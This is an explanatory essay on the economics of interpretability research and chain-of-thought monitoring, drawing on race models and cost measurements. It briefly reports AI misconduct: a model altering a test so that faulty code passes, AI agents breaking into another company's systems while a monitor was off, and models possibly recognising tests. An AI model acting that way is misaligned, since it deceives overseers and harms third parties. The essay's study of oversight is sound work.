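# Economic pressures on keeping interpretability research in AI development

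## What does it mean to keep or discard interpretability research?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs, and also the property of a model that makes such study possible. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable language models, pay researchers to do this work, and some of their design choices determine how interpretable a model is. Research and design for interpretability both take money and time. Competition for customers could lead the companies to keep investing in interpretability or to abandon it, depending partly on how much more an understandable system is worth to the people who make it, buy it or live with its effects.

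Keeping interpretability research can mean funding it, using its findings, or disclosing them. A company can pay for a finding and never use it, or use it for years without disclosing it.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

A person wrote each line of an ordinary computer program, so another person can usually work out what the line is for. A language model is a neural network, and nobody wrote most of it. Engineers specify a sequence of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. The sequence contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network huge amounts of text and repeatedly shifts the parameters slightly to improve the guesses. The resulting network often works very well, but its parts come with no explanation of what they do. In their review *Open Problems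 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Those mechanisms don't have to resemble human ones. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then wrap around, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

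Examining the network one neuron at a time doesn't help much either. A neuron is a single unit that holds a number while the model processes text. Usually, a concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Ten neurons make 45 different pairs, so a network that stores concepts as combinations of neurons can hold far more concepts than it has neurons, and a researcher can learn very little from the state of any one neuron.

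### Three things that share the name

Much current research takes the finished network and studies it after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious version: researchers reverse-engineer the network's internal computations into parts a person can understand. They break the network's activity into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. A common tool for the first step is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active, hopefully meaningful, features. It turns the activity at one point in the model into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and it must then rebuild the original activity from that list. Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers look at which texts switch an entry on, guess what it stands for, and check the guess, for example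 by forcing the entry on and watching how the output changes. (As practical tools, sparse autoencoders have had mixed results.)

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect one property that a person has chosen, such as whether a request is harmful. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the model's activity on each, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Anthropic used a probe while testing Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, to see whether the model's activity showed signs that it recognised a test. Probes are simple, but each detects only the property its maker chose. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes depend on well-chosen examples and that simple probes pick up correlations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour.

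Other researchers build models that are interpretable by design, so that people can read the workings without a separate investigation. For example, a decision tree for loan applications is a series of yes-or-no questions, so an applicant can trace which answers led to a refusal. Early models of this type were small or medium-sized. Researchers are still working on larger models of this type, including concept-bottleneck models, which first score an input on concepts that people have named and then compute the answer from those scores.

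The newest of the three is readable reasoning. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and a person or a second model can check that text for signs of trouble. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model with a programming task that altered a test so that faulty code would pass, after writing in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" the test. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's relevant behaviour or intentions by reading such text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls its two requirements legibility, meaning that a human can follow what the model writes, and coverage, meaning that the text contains the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. Faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects the model's actual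 reasoning, is a separate property that needs its own tests.

Chains of thought are useful for inspection because of how models are trained, though nobody designed them for that purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training in effect searches for whatever text helps the model reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain the reasoning that produced the answer. That is also why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several rival laboratories, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". If a model can do more of its reasoning internally, less of it needs to appear in the text. OpenAI treats reading the chain of thought as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, since each misses things the other might catch.

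A company can close its interpretability team without changing the model, so a later team could pick up the work. But if the company chooses an architecture or training method that makes the model's reasoning unreadable, hiring more researchers afterwards will not make that model's reasoning readable again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in January 2026 that developers' future choices could easily destroy the ability to read models' reasoning.

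### Four senses of keeping a finding

Keeping interpretability research most visibly means funding the people who do it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed 19 (24 percent) as mechanistic interpretability. The companies were therefore paying for the work, but the count doesn't show whether it changed any product. More than a year after that count ended, Sharkey and colleagues, some of them employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that the field still had to solve many open problems before most of the practical benefits could arrive.

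Using a method in training or release decisions is a stronger commitment than funding research on it, and that use can lapse while the funding continues. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had studied chain-of-thought monitoring at length and published a suite of 13 evaluations for it. But its monitor was not running in July 2026 when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's later statement that the monitor would probably have caught the activity.

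A company can also keep a finding by retaining a readable design when a less readable one performs better. This is probably the most expensive of the four ways to keep a finding, because the company pays again with every model it builds and every answer it serves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that a company can publish evidence about readability without retaining the more readable design. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", but released Astra anyway. Press reports suggested that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that passes internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so adds computation without adding readable text. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI may have accepted the decrease for the sake of performance, but that is an inference.

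A developer can also keep interpretability research without having a research programme on network internals, because it can work on the text a model writes without examining the network itself. According to *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently went to significant efforts to make its R1 model's chain of thought more readable.

Publishing is the sense of "keeping" research that outsiders can check most easily, but a missing paper is weak evidence that a company has dropped a line of work. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that the company regards no research area as automatically safe to publish. It decides case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Anthropic can therefore fund interpretability research and use the results while keeping them private. In their 2024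 review, Delaney and colleagues list other reasons not to publish: a result may help competitors, it may matter for national security, or the researchers may not want the bother of writing a paper.

### Costs, side benefits and other people

Some of the economics depends on the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with an equally available less safe one. Many researchers call this the "alignment tax," though they differ on what to include. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) counts only the general performance that a model loses when developers fine-tune it for safety. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, also included the development effort and the delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the safer model needs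 to match the less safe one. If it has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

The tax can be negative. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers used feedback on each step of a mathematical solution instead of on the final result alone. Such feedback makes interpretable reasoning more likely, and it also improved performance, although the researchers did not know how far this result would extend beyond mathematics.

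The monitorability tax is the part of the safety tax that comes from keeping a model's reasoning readable. In OpenAI's example, a developer replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computation for each answer.

A company can weigh these costs against any capability spillover, an improvement in a model's performance that results from research done for safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discusses the same effect under the name "capabilities externalities". In a recent example from Alibaba, *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aimed to reduce the computation a model needs to handle long texts. Language models relate words to one another through many small units called attention heads. The computation for full attention grows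 with the square of the text's length, while "linear" attention needs less computation but is worse at retrieving exact details. The team used interpretability techniques to find the heads that retrieval depended on, kept full attention for those, and switched the rest to linear attention. With seven linear heads for every full one, their model matched the long-text performance of a more conventional hybrid with only three linear layers for every full one.

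Tan and colleagues draw on a research tradition to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all contributed, so this looks like a real spillover. But the Alibaba result comes from a model with only about 1.7 billion parameters, so it does not yet show that the gain lasts as models grow. The same doubt came up in an earlier debate, under the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, about H3, a 2022 architecture whose designers credited an Anthropic interpretability paper as inspiration. One researcher replied that he knew of no such gain that had survived in larger models.

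An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller do not count it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Safer brakes protect pedestrians too, but pedestrians don't pay the manufacturer for them, so it has reason to spend less on brakes than the added safety is worth. An AI developer has the same reason to spend too little on monitoring that prevents attacks on third parties.

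### Why a company might drop a method

Sometimes a method doesn't work. If a probe misses most harmful requests, or a feature that seemed to represent one concept turns out to respond to a dozen others, a company loses nothing by dropping the method, and a monopolist or a university would drop it too. The cause in these cases is scientific failure, not economic pressure in the sense used here.

Developers may discard a method that works because it is too hard to implement or makes their models less capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour through its early training data, notes that, in general, developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to implement and do little damage to general capabilities. Developers may also discard a practical method because its benefits go to others. In their policy report, Delaney and colleagues say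 that everyone might gain if developers preserved readable reasoning, yet each developer might abandon it for fear of losing out to the rest. These two economic pressures call for different responses.

A company that looks only at profit keeps an interpretability method when the method's benefit to the company exceeds its cost. Suppose monitoring a model with such a method costs $10 million a year and brings the company $4 million in sales and avoided accidents. The company drops it. If the rest of the world would have gained $3 million, the total benefit is $7 million, which is less than the monitoring costs. If the rest of the world would have gained $20 million, the total is $24 million, and the company has dropped monitoring that was worth keeping because most of the benefit went to others. Cheaper methods would help in both cases, but a rule or subsidy to keep the monitoring going makes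 sense only in the second.

In practice nobody knows *B* precisely, and it can be hard to tell whether a method failed or was just too expensive. A probe that misses too much on a small budget might do well with better data and more staff, so "it doesn't work" may mean "it doesn't work at the price we were willing to pay". A company also has some reason to say publicly that a method didn't work, since that sounds better than saying that safety cost too much. Its stated reason is therefore evidence, but not proof, of why it dropped the method.

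## Why would competition make a company drop a safety finding?

Fear of losing out to rivals can lead every developer to give up readable reasoning. The example below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, not estimates of any real company's costs.

### Two labs and a readable design

Suppose two rival AI labs each earn $10 billion a year, and each must decide whether to use a design that keeps its next model's reasoning readable. The readable design makes a model perform 2 percent worse. For every 1 percent that a lab's model trails its rival's, the lab loses 3 percent of its revenue to that rival. If only one lab keeps the readable design, it therefore loses 6 percent of its revenue, or $600 million, to the other.

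The readable design brings the lab $150 million a year in benefits such as faster debugging. It also reduces the expected harm from accidents by $2 billion. The lab would have borne only 10 percent of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, so it saves $200 million. The other $1.8 billion is an externality, meaning harm that would have fallen on others. In total the lab gains $350 million from the design, before counting any customers it loses.

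The table shows one lab's yearly gain or loss, compared with what it would earn if both labs dropped the design.

| | Rival keeps the design | Rival drops the design |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps the design** | +$350 million | −$250 million |
| **Lab drops the design** | +$600 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab does $250 million better by dropping the design. If the rival keeps it, the lab gains $600 million by dropping it and $350 million by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the lab gains nothing by dropping it and loses $250 million by keeping it. Economists would say that dropping "dominates" keeping. Both labs therefore drop the design and gain nothing, although each could have gained $350 million if both had kept it. Outsiders suffer $3.6 billion of harm that the two designs would have prevented. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both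 sides worse off.

A lab would instead keep the design if the private value exceeded $400 million. At $450 million, it gains $650 million from the design and loses at most $600 million in revenue, so it keeps the design whatever its rival does. With the private value back at $150 million, a lab would also keep the design if it had to bear more than 22.5 percent of the harm, or if the design reduced performance by less than about 1.2 percent. Small differences in the measured performance loss could therefore determine whether a lab keeps the design.

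The $600 million is a loss to one lab but not to the two labs together, because the rival receives it. A monopolist with the same costs and benefits would keep the design, since its customers couldn't switch to a competitor.

The example treats lost revenue as lost profit, although a lab with fewer customers also spends less on computing. It leaves out the cost of building the readable design and the loss to customers who get a slightly worse model. It has no third lab that could undercut the other two, and a lab's lead in one year doesn't help it in the next. It also assumes that each lab knows all the numbers, which no real lab does.

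It also assumes that the labs choose only once. If they choose again every year, each could keep the design as long as the other does and drop it for good if the other drops it. A lab that breaks this arrangement gains $600 million once and nothing afterwards, while a lab that keeps to it gets $350 million every year. Keeping to it earns more if the lab values a dollar next year at more than about 42 cents today. But the arrangement works only if each lab can find out what the other has done.

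*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the payoffs in a similar table about the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). It argues that competitors may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. The same objection applies to the two labs only if one lab's choice affects the other's. A lab that expects its rival to copy whatever it does is choosing between $350 million and nothing, so it should keep the design.

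### Losing customers and harming outsiders

The labs have reason to drop the design because a rival can take their customers and other people bear most of the harm. In the example, the labs would keep the design if either of these were no longer true. If customers never switched, a lab would keep it for the $350 million. If a lab had to bear all of the harm, it would gain $2.15 billion from keeping the design and lose at most $600 million.

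Gan (2026) tries to separate these forces on a larger scale in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. This understates the externality, because the calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the three labs.

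In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent. Gan then removes the two forces behind this gap one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap, but the contest's share depends on the order of removal and averages 65 percent over both orders. If the labs' chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent.

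These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. In effect, Gan attributes to the contest whatever the other forces can't explain. The more reliable point is that liability alone might not be enough, because a lab that pays for more of the harm it causes still wants to beat its rivals.

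For the same reason, a rule that makes labs spend more on safety without slowing them down has a limited effect. If every lab in Gan's model had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent.

### How many rivals there are, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

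A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival with the same precautions. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

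*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. More rivals make each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking a risk. Enmity matters just as much. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

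The race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. If two teams with full enmity and µ equal to 2 know nothing about capabilities, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows its own capability, the chance is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If both know both capabilities, the chance is 42 percent, because the stronger team sets its precautions according to its lead and takes few when the lead is narrow.

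Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. More rivals can also reduce danger when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 4, the formulas give a 4.7 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 percent for five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

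In this model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

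When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Each would usually prefer that both hold back, but neither can bring that about alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. This intermediate range widens as one firm's progress cuts further into the other's profits.

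Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability is dangerous when firms can only try to outdo each other. Here that knowledge is useful, because firms can also respond when a rival breaks an arrangement. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build up a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in much of the middle range, firms can hold back only if the delay before a response is short enough.

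Readable designs look more like the second case, because a company builds a new model every few months and can choose a different design each time. But rivals can match a company's choice only if they know which design it used. Astra's design is still unconfirmed, so a competitor that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had shown any.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

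Labs can spend the same computing power on making a model more capable or on making it safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that cheaper computing can make a disaster more likely, even though it could let labs do more of both.

Each lab in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a lab with a performance of 3 has a 75 percent chance of beating a single rival with a performance of 1. Spending on safety makes a lab more likely to avoid a disaster, and every lab loses its prize if a disaster happens.

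Three numbers determine the effect of cheaper computing:

- β is how strongly performance responds to computing power. If β is 0.5, four times the computing power doubles performance.
- α is the same measure for safety.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax.

When the labs are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and each lab quadruples the computing power it uses for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the more capable model is also harder to make safe. If θ is 1, the effects cancel out. If θ is 2, the odds halve, and if θ is 0.5, they rise by about 41 percent. A lab could make up for a high θ by shifting more of its computing power to safety, but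 a rival that did not follow would then be more likely to win. Jensen and colleagues checked the result by computer at many settings but did not prove it.

A small subsidy to one lab can make a disaster more likely, but a very large one makes it very unlikely, because the other labs can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A lab that kept earning more from better performance would still have a reason to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. In both models, close competition increases the risk, so a policy that helps weaker labs catch up could make a disaster more likely.

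Whether these results apply to interpretability depends on θ, which is high if more capable models are also harder to understand and low if the same tools work equally well on models of any size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research has examined how computing power affects safety than how it affects performance.

Cheaper computing reduces one part of the monitorability tax, the cost of the extra computation a smaller model needs to reason at length. But a developer's rival also gets cheaper computing, and may spend the savings on a more capable model.

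### One provider and many business customers

AI companies also sell their models to other businesses, which have their own reasons to avoid accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

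The provider moves first and decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Next, each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/n^β

Here *n* is the amount of data used to train the model for safety, *a* is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the scale of the penalty for imperfect training. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in the model of computing prices, measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Suppose *b* is $8 and β is 0.5. The penalty per sale is then 80 cents with 100 training examples, 40 cents with 400, and 20 cents with 1,600. Halving the penalty takes four times as much data, so at some point more safety training isn't worth its cost.

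Competition between the agencies makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. This is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. With two agencies whose services are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth a third more to one agency than to the industry. With five agencies, it is worth more than twice as much to one agency as to the industry. This effect is limited because more competitors also leave each agency with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety.

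The provider may invest too little in safety training. The training helps every agency, but the provider bargains with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more for a safer model, but no single agency has a reason to pay for the others.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider receives half the benefit through flat subscription fees, and 100 of its general training examples are as useful as 10 that an agency collects for its own use. If the agencies also add their own data, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

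A minimum safety standard could help. If it applies to the agencies' finished products, it has an effect only when it is above the level they would choose anyway. The agencies then have to invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If the standard applies to the provider's model, the agencies may cut back on their own training, but total investment doesn't fall. If the standard is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the standard perfectly.

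Competition reduces safety in the two-lab example but can increase it in Tsoy's model. In Tsoy's model, a travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and gains customers. In the two-lab example, a lab with a readable design has a worse product and loses customers. Competition therefore encourages safety when buyers or sellers see a financial benefit themselves, and discourages it when they see only the cost.

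Tsoy's result applies to only part of the problem. The economic model excludes catastrophic risks and covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce. It also assumes that spending more on safety never makes an AI model less useful, so it doesn't cover a readable design that performs worse. And it includes only one provider, so no rival can win customers by releasing a less readable AI model.

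### How much of this has anyone measured?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. For example, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. But the sources behind this claim are mostly models and analyses of incentives, which explain why a company might neglect safety but do not measure how often companies do so or how much revenue they lose by being cautious.

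Some of these models assume the trade-off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that teams that follow safety precautions pay an extra cost and develop more slowly than teams that don't. That may well be true, but the model can't be evidence for it because it starts from that assumption.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from an artificial race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development under varying levels of maximum risk. Falling behind led people to choose unsafe development, which fits the models in which a weak team gambles to catch up. However, the participants didn't have lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect, as a company does.

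In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert predicted that market forces would push firms to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable. Another said that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, because of the public and regulatory backlash. In terms of the two-lab example, these experts disagree about how much of the harm a lab would bear.

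The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited. Competition has evidently not removed every safety measure, but the existence of voluntary measures doesn't show whether mainly the inexpensive ones remain.

### From fewer accidents to finding faults

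None of these models is about interpretability. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety is the probability that no disaster happens. Jensen and colleagues treat it as something a lab produces with computing power, and Tsoy treats it as training data that reduces the cost of accidents. In all three, more safety means fewer accidents by definition. Interpretability can find faults but doesn't fix them, so it doesn't reduce accidents by itself.

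Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a serious fault. An interpretability tool finds half of such faults, and the company fixes 60 percent of those it finds. The chance of releasing a faulty model then falls from 10 to 7 percent. It would fall to 5 percent if the company fixed every fault the tool found, and stay at 10 percent if it fixed none, even though the company had paid for the tool.

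Competition can therefore do damage even where a company keeps its interpretability research. A fault that researchers find shortly before a release may take weeks to fix, and a company in a close race has a reason to release the model without waiting for the fix. It might even prefer not to look for faults if a written record of one would make a later lawsuit harder to defend. The models leave out this problem because, in them, spending on safety always increases it.

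An unreliable tool can also make a company overconfident. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current interpretability techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. A company that wrongly believes it has found every serious fault may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Good tools could have a milder version of the same effect. In the model of computing prices, a lab that believes safety is cheap to achieve sees less need to spend on it. If interpretability made safety cheaper, a lab in a race might have fewer accidents but also move some of its safety spending to performance.

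*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) probably has the race model closest to interpretability. In the model, teams that ignore safety move faster and get a larger share of the market, but there is some chance that others find them out and they get nothing. If an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival, it gets 60 percent of the market instead of 50. If we leave out the cost of precautions, a one in six chance of exposure is enough to cancel that advantage.

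A readable model makes corner-cutting more likely to be exposed, so in this setting interpretability would also deter it. But the developer decides how readable its model is. A developer that takes precautions gains from being easy to inspect, because customers can then tell it apart from a careless rival. Careless developers benefit when their models are hard to inspect, so they may be the least willing to adopt a readable design even though they need it most.

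The theory also applies differently to research and to design. A team that studies finished models costs money but doesn't make them perform worse, so it doesn't drive customers to a rival. If such a team costs one of the two labs $50 million a year and brings it $100 million in private value, the lab keeps the team whatever its rival does, even though the same lab would drop the readable design. A company that funds interpretability research while releasing less readable models may simply be responding to this difference.

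However, competition can also discourage the research itself. If both labs publish their results, each can use the other's work for free. Suppose a lab could get $80 million of the $100 million by reading its rival's papers. Its own team would then add only $20 million, which is less than the team costs, so each lab would rather let the other pay. A lab can protect its investment by keeping its results private, but then nobody else can use them to find faults in other models.

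## How much performance does interpretability cost?

A company that wants interpretability can fund research on finished models, accept lower performance from a model designed to be readable, or run a monitor while customers use the model, which adds to the cost of every answer.

Suppose one of the two labs with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends $4 billion of that on computing to answer customers' requests. Its interpretability team costs $50 million, and a monitor that adds 1 percent to the computing for each answer costs $40 million. A readable design that makes the model 2 percent worse costs $600 million in lost revenue if the rival doesn't adopt one. If both labs double in size, the team can still cost $50 million, but the monitor costs $80 million and the design $1.2 billion. Competition discourages the design most, because the lost revenue goes to the rival.

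The cost of a monitor depends mostly on what it reads. A probe reads activity that the model has already computed, so it adds very little to the bill. A second language model that reads every chain of thought adds much more. If it needs a fifth as much computing as the main model, the lab's bill rises by $800 million a year, which is more than the lab would have lost by using the readable design. The lab can avoid most of this cost by screening the answers with a probe first. If the probe flags only 2 percent of them for the second model, that model costs $16 million a year, though it can't catch anything the probe missed.

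A monitor can also drive customers away if it blocks harmless requests. A service that handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand rejects 100,000 harmless requests daily. The lab could have the monitor flag suspicious requests without blocking them, but the lab may then learn of an attack only after the damage is done.

No one yet knows the size of the monitorability tax, which is what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable, so the measurements below come from other kinds of interpretability.

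### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Engineers often assume that a model people can read must be less accurate, and she wrote that people who accept this stop looking for readable models that would have worked just as well.

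Her best-known example is about COMPAS, commercial software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a short list of rules that a computer had found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check them without a computer.

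Rudin gives a general reason to expect such results. On many problems, many quite different models predict about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one, though someone still has to find it. Readable models also help people correct their data. A doctor who reads a model's list of rules may notice that it treats a missing test result as a sign of good health, and fixing that mistake could improve accuracy more than switching to a complicated model would.

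Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. People did much of the interpretation when they chose those columns. Text is a string of words, and a language model has to learn which combinations matter. Nobody has found a short list of rules that is enough to produce a conversation or a working program. Rudin's argument about large sets of good models might still apply to language, since two networks can perform equally well while one is much easier to read. Researchers have to build the readable one to find out.

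Rudin also saw an economic obstacle unrelated to accuracy. A company can charge for a secret formula, but it would struggle to charge for three short rules. Interpretable models can also take more computing and expert time to build. A company may therefore earn more from a model people can't interpret, even where interpretability doesn't reduce performance.

### What researchers have measured in language models

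In 2024, OpenAI researchers estimated how much of GPT-4's behaviour a sparse autoencoder could capture. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained one with 16 million features on the model's internal activity, then replaced the real activity at one point in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

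Cutting a model's training computation to a tenth doesn't cut its ability to a tenth. Suppose that ten times as much training computation reduces a model's prediction error by 10 percent. Replacing GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction would then raise its error by about 11 percent. That is still a large loss for a frontier developer, which may have spent a year and a great deal of money to gain as much. But OpenAI could study the reconstruction while still selling the original model, so no customer had to use the degraded version. The figure therefore measures what the autoencoder left out, not the performance lost by making a product interpretable.

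OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, from November 2025, comes closer to measuring how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one part of a network influences another. In an ordinary model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron affects many others. The researchers trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

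They then gave the models simple tasks, such as ending a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The remaining parts formed a circuit, and these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. In some cases, they could follow the whole computation step by step.

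The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Leike measures the tax as extra computation, so here it is at least 9,900 percent. A training run that would have cost $100 million would cost at least $10 billion, and every answer would also cost more, so no company in a competitive market could sell such a model as a general assistant.

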